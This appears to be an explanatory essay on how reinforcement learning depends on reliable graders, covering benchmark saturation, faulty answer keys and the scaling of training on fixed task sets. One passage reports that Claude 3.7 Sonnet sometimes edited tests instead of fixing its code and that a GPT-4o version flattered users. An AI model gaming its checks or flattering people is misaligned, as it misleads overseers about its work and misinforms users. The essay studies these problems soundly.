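Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teachers only if someone can recognise a good answer without being able to produce it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers of 600 digits, a computer still does the multiplication almost instantly, but no known method finds the factors on an ordinary computer in any practical length of time. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, because the checker only needs to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

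Most maths questions in R1's training were easy to check because someone had already solved them, and the grader compared the model's answer with a key. This works well, but it doesn't extend to problems whose answers nobody knows. Developers can sometimes get around this by starting from the answer, for instance by choosing two primes and asking the model to factor their product.

In other cases, checking is as hard as solving. Confirming that a flat is the cheapest in a city requires looking at the others, which is also how one finds it. Grading is easy in the Airbnb replica from the first section only because the developer who built the site controls all the listings. Similarly, although one failed test proves that a program has a bug, a program can pass any number of tests and still have a bug that they missed.

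The original tests for DeepSeek's contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and, from the rest, kept those that detected known wrong solutions. This method requires a collection of earlier solutions, which a new kind of task would not have.

R1's training also shows several ways a grader can be wrong or impractical. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Its science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Software engineering had good tests, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on it. DeepSeek had to use a model to grade helpfulness, and it limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of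 the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer training could lead to reward hacking.

Patel and AJ are more hopeful about such subjects. They point to rubrics, lists of written criteria that a judging model applies, and note that more than 260 physicians helped OpenAI write them for health questions. Rubrics do extend grading to work with no single right answer, but a model in training is then rewarded for satisfying the judge. The same article gives examples of the problems that can result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code, and reinforcement learning on users' preferences contributed to a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. A grader accurate enough to evaluate a model may still be too unreliable to train it, because training pushes the model towards answers that the grader wrongly rewards.

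### Harder tasks and longer attempts

Interconnects states that the optimistic case for reinforcement learning depends "entirely" on whether it can keep learning as the tasks get harder. Training on maths and code at the time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and the tasks under discussion for the next stage would need one million to 100 million.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objects that longer attempts still end in a single grade, so the model gets less information for the same compute. At ten million tokens per attempt, eight attempts use 80 million tokens and produce eight grades. Dividing a long task into graded steps would provide more information, but someone would have to decide which steps count as progress.

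Scientific and robotics tasks can also take hours or days to return a result, and real equipment is hard to copy. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training directly on such tasks, but he thought extending existing methods to more data and more subjects would keep producing gains. Tasks in maths and code could therefore remain plentiful for years while tasks that take a scientist a month remain scarce. Later experiments measured how much a model can learn from one fixed set of tasks, which affects how quickly developers need new ones.

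### How far the learning spreads

The number of tasks that developers need depends heavily on how much training transfers between skills. If practice on maths and code makes a model better at most other work, a few well-chosen subjects may be enough, even though many skills have no good grader. But if each skill improves only with its own tasks, developers cannot use such tasks to train the skills that lack a good grader. Some sceptics in 2026 based their case on these skills.

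The evidence from the first reasoning models is mixed, but R1 mostly got better at what each stage of its training rewarded. In its first round of reinforcement learning, which used only reasoning tasks, its score on AIME, a math competition, rose by 15 points. On two tests of general requests, its AlpacaEval score rose by about 6 points and its ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. In the final stage, which added general requests and graders for helpfulness, its AlpacaEval score rose by more than 25 points and its AIME score by less than two.

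OpenAI's human evaluators showed a similar pattern, strongly preferring o1-preview, the early release of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and maths, but not for some ordinary language tasks. But o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which suggests that better reasoning helps in many subjects. OpenAI did not say what o1 had trained on, so some of those gains may have come from direct practice.

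Models may also get better at long tasks by training on the parts. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, on tasks that required a browser and programming tools. Lambert read this as training in individual skills, which the system then combines over a much longer session. If that works generally, developers don't need a grader for the whole report. But training on the parts gives the model no direct practice in deciding what the report should investigate or when the evidence is good enough, and those decisions may be what makes the report useful.

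## 2023 to 2026: GPQA and other benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring models. Like a training task, each item needs an instruction, a grader, and the same kind of expert to write it. The history of benchmarks since 2023 is therefore evidence about two premises of the no-limit argument, that tasks can stay hard enough for improving models and that their graders are correct. GPQA, the science test on which OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, is a well-documented case.

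### How experts wrote GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, although they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. GPT-4 scored 39%, and guessing would give 25%.

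Rein described the procedure in a post on an NYU website. One expert wrote a question, and a second tried to answer it and commented. The writer could then revise it once before a third expert tried it. Three non-experts also attempted each question. Each question took roughly two hours of work, at almost $100 an hour, and the project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

The experts' 65% score depends on the quality of the questions as well as on the experts. When an expert disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong. Rein's team read the experts' comments and found that in 25% of the disagreements, the expert described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 74%. The other 26% of answers could be due to faulty questions or to mistakes the experts didn't notice.

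Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. On each one, either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Leaderboards often print the experts' 65% next to Diamond scores, but it comes from the unfiltered questions. The checking experts agreed with the key on Diamond almost by definition, so a model that scores 70% on it has not outperformed them. The filter also makes good questions expensive, since the $120,000 comes to about $600 for each of the 198 that passed.

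### From 39% to 96%

The table gives leading Diamond scores at various dates. The developers reported these scores themselves, except those in the first and last rows. *GPQA Diamond*, from There's AI For That, collects the developers' figures for the months around the start of 2026.

| Date | Model | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77 |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 |
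| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4 |

The best GPQA score rose by 38 points in the ten months before o1 and by about three points in the ten months before Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI measured the Argon result, which LLM Reference's *GPQA* still ranked first in late November 2026.

The same model can score quite differently depending on the prompt and settings. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller, 86.4% against Epoch AI's 84.8%, but even a gap that small would be enough to reorder the top models of late 2026.

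Testing organisations have begun to drop GPQA. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models once scores had saturated, and its *GPQA Diamond* page is now archived. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, but the firm no longer counts the test in its overall index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists GPQA as part of an index that goes back to 2023, which is reasonable because the test separates those older models well.

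### What the last eight questions can measure

A score of 96% on 198 questions means about eight wrong answers. If the questions are a sample of all the questions one could ask of this kind, the 95% sampling interval extends

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198) ≈ 0.027

on either side, from about 93.3% to 98.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model in September 2026, compares six models on Diamond, and five of them fall inside that range. Comparing models on identical questions is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because their results tend to rise and fall together on the same items. Still, the lead of Gemini 4 Argon over GPT-6 Astra is less than one question.

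Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a general measure. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which gives R. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²),

so it approaches 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so that GPQA Diamond counts as having 14. With the top five scores in OpenAI's comparison, which run from 96.0% down to 93.7%, S comes to 0.93, in the category they call very high. With all 198 questions it would be only 0.34. The exact index therefore depends a great deal on one choice, but there is little room left at the top either way.

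Some of the eight answers marked wrong may be right. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs in a relevant field, go through the Diamond questions again. The researchers marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's author. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer, and flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. Nobody has confirmed that these six are errors, and Land and Bikel considered GPQA too difficult to judge without specialists.

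Both results suggest a fault rate of three or four percent. Rein could not rule out a rate as high as 26%, though he guessed it was small. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes an unnamed researcher's review of GPQA and two other benchmarks, which found that "up to" 12% of questions were faulty and that top models scored near 98% once those questions were removed. According to the summary, faulty questions had held models to 92 or 93% on Diamond. Models have since scored higher, so either they now match some of the faulty answer keys or there are fewer faults than the summary implies.

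If exactly seven questions have wrong keys, a model that knew all the science and never matched those keys would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 190, one point lower. But models can match a wrong key by luck, or because they have learned what mistakes question writers tend to make, so Astra could have made anywhere from one to eight real errors on the other 191 questions. Rein anticipated this, arguing that a score rising above the ceiling set by faulty questions increasingly measures how well a model predicts the writers' mistakes. Reinforcement learning against the same keys would reward a model for predicting those mistakes.

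### The tests meant to last longer

Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection contains its hardest problems, which are at the level of mathematical research. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections explain at most part of the rise.

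ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. That result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI says its own harness changes two settings to resemble real use and that it did not design them for this test.

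Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across many subjects, is further from saturation. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score with tools, 65.0%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. GPT-6 Astra came closest to finishing Tier 4 but trailed its competitors here, so models are not simply moving up one common scale of difficulty.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, including 43% of those less than two years old. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four benchmarks in the sample had private questions. Larger benchmarks kept more of their ability to distinguish between models. At comparable ages, benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than the rest, so expert work does delay saturation. The study predates most of the scores above.

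### What audits found in the graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks from real code repositories, graded automatically by running tests. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults among the easier tasks. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training.

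SWE-bench Pro was supposed to be a harder replacement. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review then flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and experienced software engineers flagged 249.

If 249 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, 482 are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587, so at least 105 of its successes must be on tasks that the engineers judged broken. Some of those tasks may have faults that don't prevent a good solution from passing. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code. In any case, the last gains on this benchmark are poor evidence of better programming.

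Even careful benchmark developers can greatly underestimate how many of their problems contain errors. Before FrontierMath was revised in June 2026, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious assumption. The revision fixed errors in 42%, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some of these errors may have been minor, but the project was well funded and its developers were looking for mistakes.

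More than 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, which offered $500,000 in prizes. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* cites a FutureHouse finding that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The exam's makers later checked a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Part of the gap between a score of 65% and 100% may therefore be impossible to close by answering correctly.

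As models improve, faulty tasks account for a larger share of their failures, even if the number of faulty tasks stays the same. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tasks have graders that reject every correct answer. A weak model that fails 60% of the 960 sound tasks fails 576 of them, plus the 40 faulty ones, so about 6% of its failures come from bad graders. A strong model that fails 2% of the sound tasks fails about 19 of them, plus the same 40, so about two thirds of its failures come from bad graders. A developer who looks for hard tasks by picking the ones a strong model fails will therefore collect many broken ones.

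The same pattern appears outside programming. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and examined 94 on which every model was marked wrong but at least eight gave the same answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited these questions, with a second review instructed to defend the official answers, and the audit found fault with 59 of the 94. Clinicians have not yet confirmed the result, and models can share a misconception, so this is weaker evidence than the work of human specialists.

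Agreement among strong models is an easy way to decide which answers an expert should recheck. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar statistical method to help an expert find 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Better models may therefore make repairing a task set less work, at least while people can still settle the disputed cases.

### Fast learning, or too few good questions?

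These scores are encouraging for supporters of the no-limit view. Specialists repeatedly wrote problems that models could not solve, along with a way to grade the answers, and models solved most of them within a year or two. If that continues, some later model will almost certainly learn to solve any problem that has a reliable check. Difficulty hardly seems to matter, since Tier 4 lasted 14 months and models took about two years to reach 93% on GPQA Diamond.

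However, the scores don't show how the models learned, because developers changed pre-training, reinforcement learning and the amount of computation per answer over the same period, and each score combines the effects of all three. The tests also weren't a random sample of useful skills. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark tasks as text-only, easy to grade and possible for human experts to finish in several hours. Such tasks are unusually well suited to RLVR, so fast progress on them is weak evidence of progress on skills for which nobody has built a grader.

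Epoch's view that the recipe is obsolete and the audits both support the opposite interpretation, that people are running short of questions that are both hard enough and correctly graded. When a question is hard enough that a strong model still fails it, checking the answer can take as much expertise as writing the question. In FrontierMath, the first round of checking missed errors in more than two fifths of the problems.

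But only a particular kind of question is scarce. Epoch suggests giving up one part of the recipe and expects plenty of room for harder tests, though they would take more time and money. When its staff labelled the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the instructions first used each one, the best models scored around 40%. Epoch has also collected open mathematical problems whose solutions a program could check. Most of these are probably too hard to train on, because a model would almost never solve them.

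Optimisation problems are more promising for training. If the task is to make a program run faster, eight working programs can differ in speed, and a reward based on speed will score them differently. The score has no fixed maximum, although the gains presumably shrink as the program approaches the fastest possible version. These tasks fit the no-limit view better than questions with a single right answer.

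The record partly supports both interpretations. Developers can expect to train models to solve most short, text-based problems that have a reliable grader, so new problems of this kind are becoming hard to write and check. The no-limit view depends on how easily task writers can move on to longer, visual or open-ended work.

### Why a saturated test is not a used-up training set

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. Its questions are used up as training tasks when the model being trained can no longer learn from them, and either can happen without the other.

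A model could score 96% on GPQA Diamond by always solving 190 questions and never solving the other eight. Every group of rollouts would then be uniform, and the model would learn nothing from RLVR on these questions. Another model could get the same score by solving each of the 198 questions 96% of the time. By the mixed-group formula, 28% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain a failure, so about 55 questions would provide a training signal in each pass. The average score alone doesn't distinguish these two models. In either case, a weaker model could still learn from the questions.

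Solutions to questions that models can already answer can also contain information that a pass or fail grade discards. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave judging models only correct solutions to easy items and asked them to compare how two models had reached the answer. These comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder items with about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assumed every new model had the average ability of earlier ones. In maths and science, though, the judges failed to beat the baseline in four of ten historical comparisons, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. A grader based on such comparisons might make old tasks useful for more training, but the experiment tested only prediction.

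A benchmark can also saturate while models still have much to learn about its subject. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, just 1.4 points below GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research workflows that a model completes in a command-line terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%. These workflows are closer to what scientists do, and they showed a large improvement that GPQA's four-option questions could no longer measure.

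An unsaturated benchmark doesn't prove that useful training tasks are plentiful, because the remaining failures may come from broken graders or from problems the model never solves. Both lower the average score, so they look like room for improvement.

Benchmarks and training sets require the same experts. A physicist who writes a hard question with a dependable answer can give it to a test or to a training set, but once a model has trained on the question, it no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar problems. Developers need a continuing supply of questions for both, and far more for training. DeepSeek-R1's training included 22,000 science questions, more than 100 times as many as GPQA Diamond contains. Writing and validating 22,000 questions by GPQA's procedure would take about 44,000 hours.

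Training can tolerate somewhat more label error than benchmarks can. Land and Bikel note that ambiguous pairs of answers may still be usable for preference training, where the noise averages out over many examples, while in a benchmark every label is assumed to be correct. Averaging helps less with the hardest RLVR tasks, where success is rare. If only one rollout in 64 is rewarded, and it is rewarded for matching a wrong answer key, training reinforces the mistake.

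A large developer could easily pay for 44,000 hours at $100 each. In his post for NYU, Rein wrote that recruitment was also a serious obstacle, because people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income. His team had to rely partly on the experts' interest in the project.

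## 2025 to 2026: how much a fixed set of tasks can teach

When people who can write good questions are scarce, developers have a strong reason to get more training out of the questions they already have. Several groups have tested how much training a fixed set of tasks can provide by varying the number of repetitions, the amount of compute or the training method.

### Repeating the same problems

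Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on a collection of more than 50,000 maths problems. To test reuse, they kept the total number of problems a model worked through the same and changed how many of them were distinct. If each problem appears τ times,

distinct problems × τ = total problems.

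A run with τ = 1 used every problem once, while a run with τ = 25 had 4% as many distinct problems and went through them 25 times. All runs had the same mix of difficulty and moved from easier to harder problems.

The final error rate was about the same for every value of τ up to 25. At τ = 100 the model clearly overfitted, and what it learned carried over less well to new problems. The returns to reuse therefore start to fall between 25 and 100 repetitions, at least for the 7-billion-parameter models in the published comparison. On this evidence, a developer who wants 50,000 problems' worth of training could get most of it from 2,000 problems.

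Repeated human text loses value much sooner than repeated RLVR problems. In Chai and Xiong's pre-training experiments, the average value of repeated tokens fell by half after four to five passes at ordinary ratios of text to model size. The likely reason is that a model in pre-training sees the same tokens on every pass, whereas in RLVR it learns from new rollouts that it writes each time. It can still memorise the answers in RLVR, more easily when there are few problems.

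However, this experiment tests only whether repeats can replace new problems within a given amount of training. It doesn't show that more training on the same problems would keep helping. For that, Tan and colleagues fitted a curve in which the error rate L falls as a power of the number of problems D that the model has worked through:

ln L = −k ln D + E.

With k = 0.1, for example, ten times as much training cuts errors by 21%, and halving errors takes about a thousand times as much. Larger models had a higher k, so they learned more from the same problems, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The same type of curve fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

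### Training on one example

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that RLVR on a single problem could match RLVR on thousands. The model kept improving on other problems after it had learned to solve the training example. It also improved in other subjects, and its responses included self-reflection more often.

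One maths problem can't contain the methods needed to solve thousands of others. The model must already have known most of them from pre-training, and practice on the one problem made it use them more. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion. If one problem worked as well as thousands, small task sets can be useful, but the model also can't have learned much more from the thousands than it did from the one.

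The continued improvement is puzzling, because when the model always solves a problem, every rollout has an advantage of zero. The later gains presumably came from occasional failures or from other terms in the training objective. Probably not every problem would work, since Wang and colleagues stress that the data must be chosen well. Selection also helps with larger sets. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called LIMR, in which training on 1,400 selected maths problems worked as well as training on 8,500 unselected ones.

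### Small sets of easy and mixed problems

Bauer and colleagues ran their own test with Qwen3-4B, a small model, using three kinds of problem that a program can generate and check. In a counting problem, the model might have to find how many numbers from 1 to 100 are both even and divisible by 3. The graph problems involve networks of points and lines, and in the spatial problems the model has to work out where objects end up after a series of moves.

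The researchers graded each problem's difficulty by how many of ten existing models solved it. They then trained Qwen3-4B either on easy problems alone or on equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each trained version solved.

| Training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
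| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

The study's headline finding is that problems of mixed difficulty give up to five times the sample efficiency of easy ones. That figure comes from the counting problems, where 100 mixed problems did as well as 500 easy ones. On the graph problems, the easy sets did slightly better than the mixed sets at every size.

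The evidence for a general factor of five is weak. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and with 200 test problems the sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. The test also contained all three levels of difficulty, so the mixed sets resembled it more closely. Still, training on 100 easy counting problems became unstable and left the model worse than before, while training on 100 mixed ones did not. This suggests that variety can matter more than quantity when the set is very small.

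Training on more problems sometimes gave worse results. With mixed counting problems, the score fell from 44.2% to 35.5% as the training set grew from 100 to 500. All the counting runs lasted 300 steps, so a model with 500 problems practised each one far less often, and its validation score was still rising when training stopped. In the graph runs, the grader couldn't extract an answer from roughly 60 to 70% of rollouts, mostly because the model had reached its token limit. Adding problems would not have fixed the short training in the counting runs or the missing answers in the graph runs.

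### The ceiling of a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to study how far a model improves on fixed data. They mostly trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The first pass over the training problems usually took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours amounted to roughly ten passes.

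They found that the pass rate on the test problems follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

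As an example, take A = 0.61 and B = 2, which are close to fitted values for their final recipe, ScaleRL, and assume that R₀ = 0.35 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours. After 6,000 GPU-hours, (3,000/6,000)² is 0.25, and the pass rate is

0.35 + 0.26/1.25 ≈ 0.56.

Doubling the compute to 12,000 GPU-hours raises it to about 0.59, and doubling again to 24,000 adds only about one percentage point. A developer who looked only at the last doubling might well conclude that the model had nothing left to learn from the problems.

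The curve predicted real runs well. For the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. A power law fitted over nearly the same period wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. Tan and colleagues' curve is also a power law, in which errors keep falling towards zero, so it may describe only the part of training before improvement levels off.

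Khatri and colleagues moved this ceiling considerably without adding any problems, as the table shows, so reaching such a ceiling does not necessarily mean that a task set is used up.

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic (32-bit) in the model's output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO's loss function | Higher ceiling |
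| Ignoring problems whose rollouts all get the same grade | Higher ceiling |
| Up to 32,000 generated tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating and training continuously, without waiting for whole batches | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| A different way of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

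The loss functions differ in how they limit the effect of rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. The improvement from 32-bit arithmetic had nothing to do with the tasks. The software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them had computed slightly different probabilities, which lowered performance by nine percentage points. A developer who saw the first curve level off at 0.52 could have spent a lot of money on new problems without finding the fault.

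These effects don't simply add up. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached almost the same ceiling, given an error margin of about 0.02, and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. For instance, a good loss function seems to make up for less precise arithmetic. But Khatri and colleagues warn in their conference slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

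The experiments provide less evidence about what new tasks would add, because each fitted curve applies to one model and one set of training data, and the main comparisons did not vary the number of problems. ScaleRL removed problems from later passes once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, and an early comparison showed a higher ceiling as a result. The slides instead list this kind of change under training efficiency, so its effect on the ceiling is uncertain. Either way, the useful part of a fixed set shrinks as the model learns, even if better methods get more out of what remains.

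### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, its limits come from pre-training and new tasks will eventually stop helping. If it can add abilities, each round of training may make harder tasks useful. Researchers have tried to settle this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

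1 − (1 − p)^k.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RLVR can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves problem X half the time and problem Y 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 25.5%. Training raises its success rate on X to 95% and lowers its success rate on Y to zero, which brings pass@1 to 47.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only X.

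On this view, training shifts probability towards methods that already work and away from rarer ones. This fits the single-example result, and it would mean that much of the apparent learning in RLVR is the model choosing better among things it learned in pre-training.

ProRL, by Liu and colleagues (2025), was an early reply. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, with measures to keep the model's answers varied and training stable. They reported that it found solution strategies the base model lacked. If they are right, RLVR had looked more limited than it is because earlier training runs were short.

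In another reply, Wen and colleagues questioned the use of pass@k. A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues proposed a version of pass@k that also requires correct reasoning, and concluded from it that RLVR does extend reasoning ability.

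Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in maths, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

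They also sorted 16 answers per question from each Qwen model by the strategy used, such as deriving a formula or searching through every case. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. For one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

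This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time will be missing from a set of 16 attempts about 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can make pass@k rise on some tasks and fall on others. A rise in pass@1024 is therefore compatible with either side of the dispute.

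The distinction matters less to developers than it may seem. Raising the success rate on a task from one in a thousand to one in two is a large practical gain, whether or not the ability is new. It also moves the task into the range where RLVR learns quickly, and skill at that task may help with harder ones. Tasks that the base model never solves would limit this process, and the BoxNet result doesn't show that RLVR can learn a task without any initial successes.

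Developers also can't count on one set of tasks to improve everything else. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on maths helped with other maths tests but did very little for programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same problems, the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside maths. Gains in other subjects like those Wang and colleagues found are therefore not guaranteed, and a developer who wants a broad range of skills probably needs a broad range of tasks, even if each task can be reused many times.

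### Running short of compute first

A developer is short of data when more training on its existing tasks no longer helps but new tasks would. It is short of compute when the existing tasks could still improve the model but it can't run enough rollouts. Bauer and colleagues' counting runs with 500 problems look like a shortage of compute, even though the score was lower with a larger data set. The two shortages can look the same from outside, since progress slows in both cases.

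In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that limits on compute would soon slow the growth of reinforcement learning, regardless of the supply of tasks. OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which it announced and released within months of each other. Total training compute at the leading developers was growing only about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute can grow faster than the total while it is a small share, but once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only about as fast.

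The timing depends on the size of the initial gap. Epoch AI put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10²³ operations, and the largest total training runs at more than 10²⁶. The gap is then a factor of about 170. If one side grows tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, and the other fourfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year and closes in

ln(170)/ln(250) ≈ 0.93 years,

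or about eleven months.

The estimate for R1 may be too high. It assumes about two trillion generated tokens, but DeepSeek's 5.3 million rollouts for R1-Zero would come to only about 64 billion at 12,000 tokens each. A starting point thirty times lower would delay the crossing by about seven months, so the argument holds even if this figure is far off. xAI's chart at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

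Epoch AI treated a shortage of suitable problems as a separate risk from a slowdown in compute growth. Developers might be unable to find, write or generate enough varied problems to use their compute. Even with plenty of problems, progress could slow once the tenfold increases in compute ended, though better methods or data could keep it going.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made a more pessimistic case about compute. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compared how much a model can learn from each token it processes. In the later part of pre-training, he estimates, the next token carries about three bits of information that the model couldn't predict. In RLVR, a whole rollout ends in one pass or fail grade. If the model's pass rate is p, the average information in that grade is

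H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail result provides an average of one bit of information at a pass rate of 50% and only 0.14 bits at 2%. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, one bit works out to 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pre-training. If it takes a million tokens, the amount per token is three million times less than in pre-training.

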